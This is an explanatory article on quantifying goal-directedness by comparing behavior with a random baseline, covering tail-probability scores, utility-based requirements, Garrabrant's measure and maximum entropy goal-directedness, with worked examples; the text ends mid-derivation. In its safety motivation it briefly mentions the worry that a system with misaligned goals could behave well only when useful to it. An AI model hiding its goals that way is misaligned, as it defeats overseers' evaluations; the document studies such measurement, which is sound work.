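# Measuring goal-directedness by how far behavior deviates from a random baseline

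## What is being measured, and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. People, animals, companies and computer programs can all have more or less of it. Several researchers, most of whom work on AI safety, have proposed measuring it by describing how the system would behave if it picked its actions at random, then working out how rarely it would do what it actually did.

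In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each intersection, but can confidently predict before getting in that it will reach the airport. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. To make it, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants them to make the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

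Random turning would rarely end at the airport. Suppose the trip has ten intersections with three exits each, and 20 of the 59,049 possible sequences of turns lead to the airport. A driver who chose each exit uniformly at random would arrive about once in 2,950 trips.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can predict a pinball's path off all its bumpers either, yet everyone knows it will fall into the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another reader answered that the two predictions need different knowledge. The odds of each bounce are enough to predict that the ball reaches the hole, but an observer's guesses at each of Garry Kasparov's chess moves are not enough to predict that he wins. For that, the observer must know that Kasparov is trying to win. This answer seems right, and comparing behavior with chance is consistent with it. A ball that bounces at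 random still ends in the hole, so reaching the hole adds nothing to its score.

### Why people want a number

The main motive for measuring goal-directedness is safety. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that an AI system can pursue a goal its developers did not intend only if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers could use a measure during training, either to make a model more autonomous or to watch for too much autonomy. They also think that ethics often calls for partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to pursue the goal of making money, but not by fraud.

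Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer would not serve these purposes well. In a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. The ranking has more than one dimension, since they judge the Go program AlphaGo more coherent than a human, though it has far fewer options to choose from.

One can ask whether a system pursues a goal at all, how strongly it pursues it, and which goal it is. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behavior, deals mostly with which goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, set out to measure how strongly. In practice these questions can be hard to separate, because a system can score high for one goal while also being drawn, more weakly, to something else. Arghal, Chen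 and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through small mazes to a goal square, and one version included a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

Goal-directed behavior can also be graded without comparing it to chance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts systems into levels on dimensions such as purpose and coherence. Purely reactive behavior is at level 0 for purpose. But there is no established way to attribute goals reliably, which Arghal and colleagues take as their starting point.

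### The mouse and the vocabulary

MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use an example small enough to calculate by hand. A mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can observe where the cheese is. It then moves left or right, and gets the cheese only if it picks the correct side. It moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a mouse moving at random.

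A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the cheese is on the left, this mouse's policy gives 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right; when it is on the right, the probabilities swap. The *uniform policy* gives every available action the same probability, here 0.5. It is the usual *baseline*, the distribution an observer compares behavior with to judge whether it is unusual.

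A *utility function* represents a supposed goal by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that fit the goal better. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the mouse's expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The uniform policy gets 0, and a mouse that always got the cheese would get 1.

*Bits* and *nats* are units for improbability. An event of probability p scores −log₂ p bits, so a coin landing heads scores 1 bit and an event of probability 1/8 scores 3. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so taking the logarithm makes their scores add. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The arrival at the airport, at one chance in 2,950, scores 11.5 bits or 8.0 nats. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) expresses the hope behind this choice of unit, which is that optimization, like information,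 has one scale across very different contexts.

*Entropy* is the average improbability of a policy's own actions, so it measures how random the policy is. The uniform policy has an entropy of 1 bit per move. The mouse's policy has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an entropy of zero, because an observer who knew where the cheese was could predict its move with certainty.

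*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio by which one distribution differs from another. For each action, divide the policy's probability by the baseline's, take the logarithm, and average the results using the policy's own probabilities:

KL(policy, baseline) = Σ policy(a) × log₂ [policy(a) / baseline(a)]

A move toward the cheese contributes log₂(0.8/0.5), about +0.68 bits, and a move away contributes log₂(0.2/0.5), about −1.32 bits. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 and adding them gives 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. This is the average evidence that one run gives for the 0.8 policy over a coin-flipping mouse. Ten runs give only 2.8 bits on average, which corresponds to a factor of about seven in the odds.

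The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If we average with the baseline's probabilities and put the baseline on top of the ratio, we get 0.32 bits for the same mouse. In the original order, the divergence is infinite whenever the system does something that has zero probability under the baseline.

Here are four mice side by side. The one that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, will matter shortly.

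| Policy | Chance of cheese | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) | KL from uniform (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toward cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always toward cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This mouse makes only one choice. For repeated choices, most researchers use a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The mazes of Arghal and colleagues are MDPs. The states are the squares of the grid (49 on a 7-by-7 grid), and the actions are up, down, left and right. The *dynamics* are the environment's rules for what happens after each action. A move into an open square succeeds, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

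The environment's dynamics can also be random. In CliffWorld, a grid that MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use for experiments, wind carries the agent one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. If a policy picks "right" with probability 0.8, the agent picks "right" and is not moved by the wind with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, where the 0.8 comes from the policy and the 0.7 from the environment.

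### When a goal is worth ascribing

Most of the literature relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why a predictable surplus of cheese should count as a goal, since this arithmetic does not. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy of prediction called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further those wants. On Dennett's view, any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", as *Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) puts it.

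Chess illustrates how the stance improves prediction. A position usually offers many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves and the stance correctly narrows them to six equally likely ones, the observer gains log₂(30/6), about 2.3 bits per move, over a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build their measure on the same idea. They call a system goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behavior well by assuming it is optimizing that function.

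Dennett acknowledges that the intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern, by treating it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He argues that the lectern still doesn't qualify as an agent, because ascribing beliefs and desires has to add predictive power, and here everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

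Whether attributing a purpose improves prediction may depend on who is predicting. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. One of them competes with an Earthling who overhears Mrs. Gardner being told on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every intersection and every near-collision. As in the airport case, Dennett argues that a Martian who never saw the husband as having a purpose would miss a real pattern, which persists across endless variation in the physical details.

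Researchers disagree about how objectively a system can be called goal-directed. Xu and Rivera summarize the intentional stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett explicitly discourages that reading, writing that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score only reflects how well a system fits the formal model somebody chose for it. These positions are closer than they sound, because the score is a matter of fact once an observer has fixed the goal, the formula and the baseline. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nothing in the behavior determines those choices.

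### Abilities and mere regularities

Goal-directedness is easily confused with capability. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a given goal. They found that most models estimate a block's height reasonably well when that is the whole task, but much worse when it is one step in building a tower, often because they take too few measurements. In the tower task, these models did not fully use an ability they had. Everitt and colleagues criticize earlier measures, including one by MacDermott and colleagues, for largely recording task performance, which arguably reveals more about capability than about goal-directedness.

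The mouse example shows why this complaint is hard to answer. One mouse might always follow its nose, which is right 80% of the time. Another might smell perfectly but wander off on one run in five. Both have the same policy relative to the cheese's actual location, so any score computed from that policy alone is the same for both. Arghal and colleagues face this problem with their language model, whose moves became less optimal as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. That decline may reflect harder mazes rather than a weaker goal. They also worry that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so was useful to it, so they examine the model's internal activations as well as its moves.

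As an extreme case, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behavior is the same as its random behavior, and a comparison with chance gives it a score of zero. Zero is a sensible score for a stone, but a paralyzed mouse that craved cheese would also score zero.

Goal-directedness can also be confused with plain regularity. A fair coin lands heads 30 times running about once in a billion tries, so such a run is worth 30 bits. As Yudkowsky remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), we still need not say that the coin wants to land heads, since "the coin always comes up heads" is an adequate description. Similarly, the mouse that always goes left is a full bit from the uniform policy, further than the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, but it does no better than chance at getting cheese. To indicate a goal, a departure from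 randomness must therefore favor some outcome.

By Yudkowsky's test, describing a system as having a goal is justified when an observer can disturb the system and lose track of its intermediate steps, but still predict a narrow final outcome. MacDermott and colleagues (2023) make a similar point with the example of Mr. Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If the grass stopped needing water, he would presumably stop watering it. The equivalent experiment for the mouse is to move the cheese and see whether the mouse changes direction, which it will do if it is seeking the cheese but not if it simply goes left.

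### The choices a measurer has to make

The measurer first has to choose a goal, or a set of candidate goals. Yudkowsky notes the danger of choosing one after seeing the behavior, since for any random-looking string of 30 coin flips, someone can posit a mind that wanted exactly that string. If the observer infers the goal from the behavior, identifying the goal uses up some of the evidence, which leaves less to show that the behavior is goal-directed.

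The *tail-probability score* is the negative logarithm of the baseline's chance of doing at least as well as the system did. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG; MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than the uniform policy does. The two can differ a good deal. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has a tail-probability score of 1 bit when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, an average of 0.8 bits per run, while its MEG is 0.28 bits.

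Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. A driver who turns at random reaches the airport once in 2,950 trips, and the friend's 11.5 bits are measured against that baseline. A driver who picks one of 500 neighborhoods at random and goes straight there reaches the airport once in 500 trips, which lowers the friend's measurement to 9 bits.

The measurer must also decide whether the random baseline accounts for the dynamics, meaning how actions lead to outcomes. If every road in the city led to the airport, a driver turning at random would get there too, so the friend would deserve no credit for arriving. An observer who compared the friend's destination with one picked at random, ignoring the roads, would still give the friend credit.

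The last thing to specify is how much behavior to observe. However much the mouse wants the cheese, a single run of the maze can yield at most one bit when measured against the uniform policy.

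## Scoring an outcome by how rarely chance does as well

The tail-probability score comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, where Yudkowsky calls the quantity *optimization power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline probability P for each:

score(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the system brings about the second best. Chance does at least that well 2 times in 8, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the maximum here. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

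When an action's result is uncertain, its score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An action that leads to the best of the eight outcomes half the time and the fourth best the other half scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain.

A random pick from the eight scores 1.09 bits on average, so an action that scores 1 bit here is slightly worse than chance. Anyone who reports an average score should therefore report the baseline's average too.

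Yudkowsky also sketches a version that scores plans. Given a utility function and the probable consequences of each plan, the observer measures how rarely a plan drawn at random from the space of all plans would have expected utility at least as high. This version doesn't give a bad plan credit for a lucky result.

He interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be if they assumed nothing was optimizing, and concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. One commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, because the score measures only how improbable the outcome is by chance. To judge whether an optimizer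 is present, we also need to know how probable the same outcome would be if there were one.

### What a ranking leaves out

The score doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits whether the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, which makes it nearly as good as the best, or 10, 1 and 0, which makes it nearly as bad as the worst. Alex Altair (2012) makes the same criticism for continuous distributions in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. If the probabilities stay the same, making the outcomes above the achieved one arbitrarily good doesn't change the score, even though the system then missed a great deal. Making the outcomes below it arbitrarily bad doesn't change the score either, even though the system then avoided a great deal.

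When an action's result is uncertain, this score can rank actions in the wrong order. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, that are equally likely under the baseline. A safe action always gets the 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble gets 0 or 4 with equal probability and scores half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is 2, which is lower than the safe action's 3 and the baseline's average of 2.33.

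*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking alone can't compare such actions. In its example, one agent gets the best outcome or the third best with equal probability, and another gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. To say which did better on average, we need to know how far apart the outcomes are. The tail-probability score takes these distances from the baseline. If the four outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. But if the outcomes are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second agent's expected utility is 8.91 and the first's is only 5.5. The post concludes that once we turn the ranking into numbers and average them, we are back to maximizing a value function, which casts doubt on what the ranking added.

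MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to put utilities back into Yudkowsky's formula. His version asks what share of the baseline's probability lies on outcomes at least as good as this one. Theirs asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from those outcomes, measuring each outcome's utility from the worst one so that adding a constant to every utility changes nothing:

score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(worst)), over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ]

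The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes always has a share of 1 and a score of 0. This is true whether its utility is 9 or 1, so the formula doesn't distinguish between the cases that make the ranking look inadequate.

Its more serious problem is sensitivity to outcomes that can't happen. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, the best outcome accounts for 10/11 of the total and scores 0.14 bits. Suppose a fourth outcome is added with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero. Measured from this new worst outcome, the other three are all worth about a million, so the best one's share falls to about a third and its score rises to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula for this reason. They write that a bad enough impossible outcome makes the score arbitrarily low, but it actually moves the score toward Yudkowsky's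 original, in which the sizes of the utilities don't matter.

### Six requirements and what they imply

After this failure, they wrote down the conditions a utility-based measure should satisfy. Let p be the baseline distribution over outcomes, q and r the distributions that two actions produce, u the utility function, and E_q[u] the expected utility under q. The measure OP(p, q, u) returns a number.

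| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes in the inputs never make the score jump |
| Invariance under positive scaling | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 | Doubling every utility changes nothing |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) | Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q[u] = E_p[u] | An action that does no better or worse than the baseline scores zero |
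| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q[u] > E_r[u] | More expected utility means a higher score |
| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores |

The two invariance requirements exist because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. It represents how someone trades off risky options, and multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change those trade-offs. Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with information theory, where the entropy of a distribution is the average information content of its outcomes. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and adding an impossible outcome shouldn't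 break it.

The tail-probability score satisfies both kinds of invariance and convex-linearity, but fails the other three conditions. It fails strict monotonicity, as the safe action and the gamble show. It has the wrong zero point, because it is zero only for an action that always produces the worst outcome. It also fails continuity. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3.999 and 4. The best scores 1.58 bits. If the middle outcome's value rises to 4, it counts as at least as good as the best, whose score drops to 0.58 bits.

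Measures that satisfy all six do exist, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that every one of them is expected utility on a different scale. The proof is short:

1. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties. By convex-linearity, the score of q is therefore the average, under q, of the scores for getting each outcome for certain. Call the score for getting x for certain v(x). Then OP(p, q, u) = E_q[v], so v is itself a utility function.
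2. By strict monotonicity, v ranks distributions in the same order as u. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern states that two utility functions that rank all distributions alike differ only in unit and zero point, so v = au + b for some positive a.
3. The baseline has to score zero, so E_p[v] = 0, which makes b equal to −aE_p[u].

Putting these together gives

OP(p, q, u) = a × (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

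The factor a may depend on the baseline and on the utility function, provided that it changes continuously and cancels any change of unit. It can't depend on the action.

The authors treat this as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting the six requirements will be interesting, but acknowledge that a subtler choice of *a* could prove them wrong. One candidate is to divide by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which works whenever utility varies under the baseline. (A commenter on Altair's post proposed something similar, using the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options.) The safe action then scores (3 − 2.33)/1.70, or 0.39 standard deviations. This scale reflects rarity. Guaranteeing heads on a fair coin scores 1, while guaranteeing a win in a lottery that chance wins once in a million tries scores about 1,000. The scale isn't in bits,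 but it seems to be more than a restatement of expected utility.

Altair's own 2012 proposal uses a different divisor. He wanted the measure to be positive whenever expected utility is rising, and a constant amount of optimization power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, so he divided the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. In the table's setting, the formula is (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|, which satisfies every requirement except invariance under translation. The safe action scores 0.29, but 0.0065 if we add 100 to every utility. Altair saw that his formula needs a true zero of utility, and suggested that having no resources at all might be one.

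John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility with bits in another way, through description length. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes that are more likely under a model, using −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p. Wentworth turns a utility function into such a model by making each outcome's probability proportional to an exponential of its utility. With powers of 2, outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length in this code.

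The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't determine how much optimization took place. Doubling the utilities leaves the preferences the same but widens the gap between the best and second-best outcomes from 1 bit to 2. Wentworth acknowledges that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for every choice of scale. He hopes the equivalence will give us a more meaningful way to read a utility function, as a description of the world the optimizer is trying to bring about.

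### Garrabrant's measure

If six requirements leave only rescaled expected utility, one of them may have to go. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least this good. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the formula is

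OP⁺(p, q, u) = the minimum of KL(p, r) over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

Here p is the default distribution, which describes what would have happened without the action. Deciding where p comes from is part of choosing a baseline. The divergence takes p as its first argument, so its average is weighted by p.

The default gives probability 1/3 to each of the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. The safe action guarantees the outcome worth 3, so among the distributions with an expected utility of at least 3, we need the one closest to the default.

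One way to get there is to move probability from the worst outcome to the middle one until the average reaches 3. This gives probabilities of 1/9, 5/9 and 1/3, at a cost of 0.28 bits. Moving probability from the worst outcome to the best is more efficient, because each bit of probability moved adds 4 units of utility instead of 3. It gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, whose expected utility is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The cost is

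(1/3) × [log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂(2/3)] = (1/3) × (1 + 0 − 0.58) = 0.14 bits

No distribution achieves a result this good with less divergence from the default. At the minimum, the ratio p(x)/r(x) must decrease linearly as utility u rises, and here the ratios 2, 1 and 2/3 equal 2 − u/3. The safe action therefore scores 0.14 bits. The action's own divergence from the default is infinite, because it reduces two outcomes to probability zero, but the score counts only the divergence that a result this good requires.

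Results worse than the default need a separate term. The formula above gives them all zero, because leaving things alone would already have been good enough. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore subtract the least disturbance needed to get from the action's distribution back to something as good as the default:

OP⁻(p, q, u) = the minimum of KL(q, r) over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_p[u]

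The gamble has an expected utility of 2, and the default has 2.33. The smallest change that makes the gamble match the default raises the chance of getting the 4 from 1/2 to 7/12. This is a change of 0.02 bits, so the gamble scores −0.02. Garrabrant's measure therefore ranks the safe action above the gamble, as expected utility does, whereas Yudkowsky's ranks the gamble higher.

This negative term is meant for accidental or collateral damage. For a system that deliberately makes things worse, the authors think it more natural to start from the default and find the smallest disturbance that would do at least as much harm.

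The combined measure satisfies the first five requirements but fails the sixth, convex-linearity. If a fair coin decides between taking the safe action (0.14 bits) and leaving things alone (0 bits), convex-linearity requires a score of 0.07 bits. The actual score is 0.03, because the first small improvement over the default adds very little to the score and later ones add progressively more. So there is no way to score individual outcomes such that their average equals the score of an action. The paper compares this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information, and suggests that how much it matters depends on how much one liked the analogy with information theory.

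They find the measure interesting and "not obviously weird", but its behavior at the top of the scale is a reason to doubt the second claim. An action that guarantees the best of the three outcomes scores infinity, because only one distribution is that good and it gives zero probability to two outcomes that the default allows. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same action 1.58 bits. If we swap the two distributions and minimize KL(r, p) instead, the guarantee also scores 1.58 bits, and the safe action scores 0.12 bits instead of 0.14. The limit theorem that links the two measures when there are many observations also uses the swapped order.

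### Difficult results and desirable ones

None of these scores depends on how hard the outcome was to achieve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a landscape full of hills. If the two landscapes are the same size and the target is equally small in each, the scores are equal, though the second optimizer seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this is about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that stumps one mind may be trivial for another. A program can now play perfect checkers as mechanically as water runs downhill, and he thought the commenter's reasoning would imply that playing checkers takes no optimization power.

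A commenter raised a similar problem with Wentworth about physical effort. Suppose one person wants to put ten heavy rocks in the bottom row of a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and another wants them in the top row. Each wants one of about 17 trillion arrangements, so each outcome scores 44 bits if all arrangements are equally likely, but filling the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that the energy matters because people could have used it for something else. If the observer also scores those other uses, the score can reflect the extra energy needed to fill the top row. This answer is reasonable, but it requires the observer to score much more than the wall.

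The sharpest version of the complaint concerns the fourth and fifth requirements in the table. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone maximizing income who could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity requires the robbery to count as less optimization, even though it is presumably harder. The commenter suggested that optimization power should measure how difficult a state of affairs is to achieve, not how desirable it is.

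The authors called this very reasonable but gave two considerations on the other side. First, we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. If a person neither enjoys robbing banks nor makes much money from it, their ability to do it isn't so impressive. Second, as an afterthought, they suggested that desirability may be a rough guide to how many options someone had. A very good result suggests many options in a way that a very difficult one doesn't, because people choose what they want and don't generally aim for difficulty.

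Garrabrant's measure tracks usefulness. The robbery's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced the same expected income, however much the robbery actually disturbs the world. If the robbery and the better-paid job both beat the default, the robbery always scores lower.

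## Scoring a policy by how well a goal predicts its actions

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than the uniform policy does. The tail-probability score and Garrabrant's measure start from outcomes instead.

A utility function can't predict actions by itself, because the observer also needs to know how good the system is at pursuing it. A mouse may want cheese and still miss it one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for every level of competence and keep the one that works best:

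1. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the mouse could attain anything from −1 to 1.
2. For each of these values, find the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it. This *maximum entropy policy* does exactly as well as required and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Among all these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actions. Its predictive accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system took, added up over all decisions.
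4. Subtract the predictive accuracy of the uniform policy.

In symbols, for a policy π,

MEG(π) = the maximum over maximum entropy policies m of E_π[ Σ (log m(a|s) − log 1/|A|) ]

where |A| is the number of available actions and the sum runs over decisions. The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats.

When the system makes only one decision, every maximum entropy policy has the same form:

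m(a|s) = exp(β × E[u|s,a]) / Σ exp(β × E[u|s,a′])

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is uniform, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more reliably. When β is negative, the policy favors worse actions.

If a mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, the policy that best predicts its behavior does so with the same probability. The odds of going toward the cheese are e^β to e^−β, which is 4 to 1 when β = log 2, or 0.69. The predictive accuracy is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for the uniform policy. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. The paper labels this policy with a utility of 0.8, but that is its probability of getting the cheese, and its expected utility is 0.6. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best β is infinite, the predictive accuracy is 0, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

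The mouse that always goes left is as predictable as the perfect one, but it scores zero because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its actions. A maximum entropy policy for cheese gives some probability p to the cheese's side, and this mouse picks that side half the time. The policy's average log probability for the mouse's actions is therefore the average of log p and log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the uniform policy.

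The paper uses the maximum entropy policy because the most random policy adds the fewest assumptions. The work on inverse reinforcement learning that MEG adapts also provides a mathematical reason. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) consider an observer who knows only certain averages of a system's behavior, while an adversary chooses the actual policy from all those that match these averages. They prove that predicting with the maximum entropy policy gives the observer the best worst-case guarantee.

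### Three properties

Multiplying every utility by a nonzero number, or adding a constant, doesn't change MEG. Policies that had the same expected utility before the change still have the same expected utility after it. The expected utility at each level of competence may be different, but the most random policy at that level is the same as before, and MEG depends on the utility function only through these most random policies.

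Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best β halves. A simpler method would put the utility function straight into the formula with β fixed at 1, as researchers often do in inverse reinforcement learning, but its results would depend on the scale of the utilities. Doubling them would raise the predictive accuracy for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, it would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

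The second property is that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |A| over all decisions. The same early reader pointed out that the original proof of the lower bound was faulty, because a bad prediction can have arbitrarily low predictive accuracy. MacDermott agreed and replaced it with a proof based on the uniform policy, which is one of the maximum entropy policies. Its advantage over itself is zero, so the best prediction must score at least zero. If the system acts uniformly, no prediction beats the uniform one, so MEG is zero.

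Each decision adds at most log |A| to MEG, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. A system reaches this maximum if it follows a unique optimal policy. Some optimal policy is always deterministic, so a unique one must be deterministic, and it is in the set because no other policy attains its expected utility. The maximum grows with the number of decisions. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not purely random, since a longer task can provide more evidence.

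The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so there is only one level of competence, and the most random policy at that level is the uniform one.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that cases like a grid with no cheese in it are a problem for the definition of MEG. Every strategy is optimal in that grid, so walking around at random can't be distinguished from seeking cheese. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but because zero is also the highest score any behavior could get, they argue that all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This would follow if MEG measured how close a policy comes to the highest possible score. But if MEG measures evidence that a policy pursues a goal, zero is the right answer, because no movement in a grid without cheese is evidence of wanting cheese.

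They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result may depend on how we formalize the case. The choice of utility function does change the result. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies are equally good and the proof applies unchanged. If falling in sooner is worth more, the mouse's moves affect its utility and its score can be positive.

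### Computing it for repeated decisions

With several decisions, an action's value depends on what the system does later. Ziebart and colleagues handle this with a procedure now known as *soft value iteration*, which starts from the last decision and works backward. Let Q be the value of an action in a state and V the value of the state. For each β,

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s,a))

Q(s,a) = expected utility now + the average of V over the states that may follow

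At the last decision, Q is the expected utility. The resulting policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s,a)). Ordinary value iteration, which finds optimal policies, replaces the first formula with the highest Q. MacDermott and colleagues prove that each attainable expected utility in an MDP has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy always has this form.

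Suppose the cheese is two squares away, so the mouse needs two correct moves. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. Take β = log 4. After a correct first move, moving toward the cheese is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0. The odds are 4 to 1, so the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the value of this position is log(4 + 1)/log 4 ≈ 1.16. After a wrong first move, both second moves are worth 0, and the value is log(1 + 1)/log 4 = 0.5. This value is above 0, even though the mouse can no longer reach the cheese, because the procedure also rewards acting at random.

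The two options at the first move are therefore worth 1.16 and 0.5. The odds are 5 to 2, so the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 5/7. It gets the cheese with probability 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7.

What remains is to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that as β changes, the predictive accuracy changes at the rate

E_π[u] − E_β[u]

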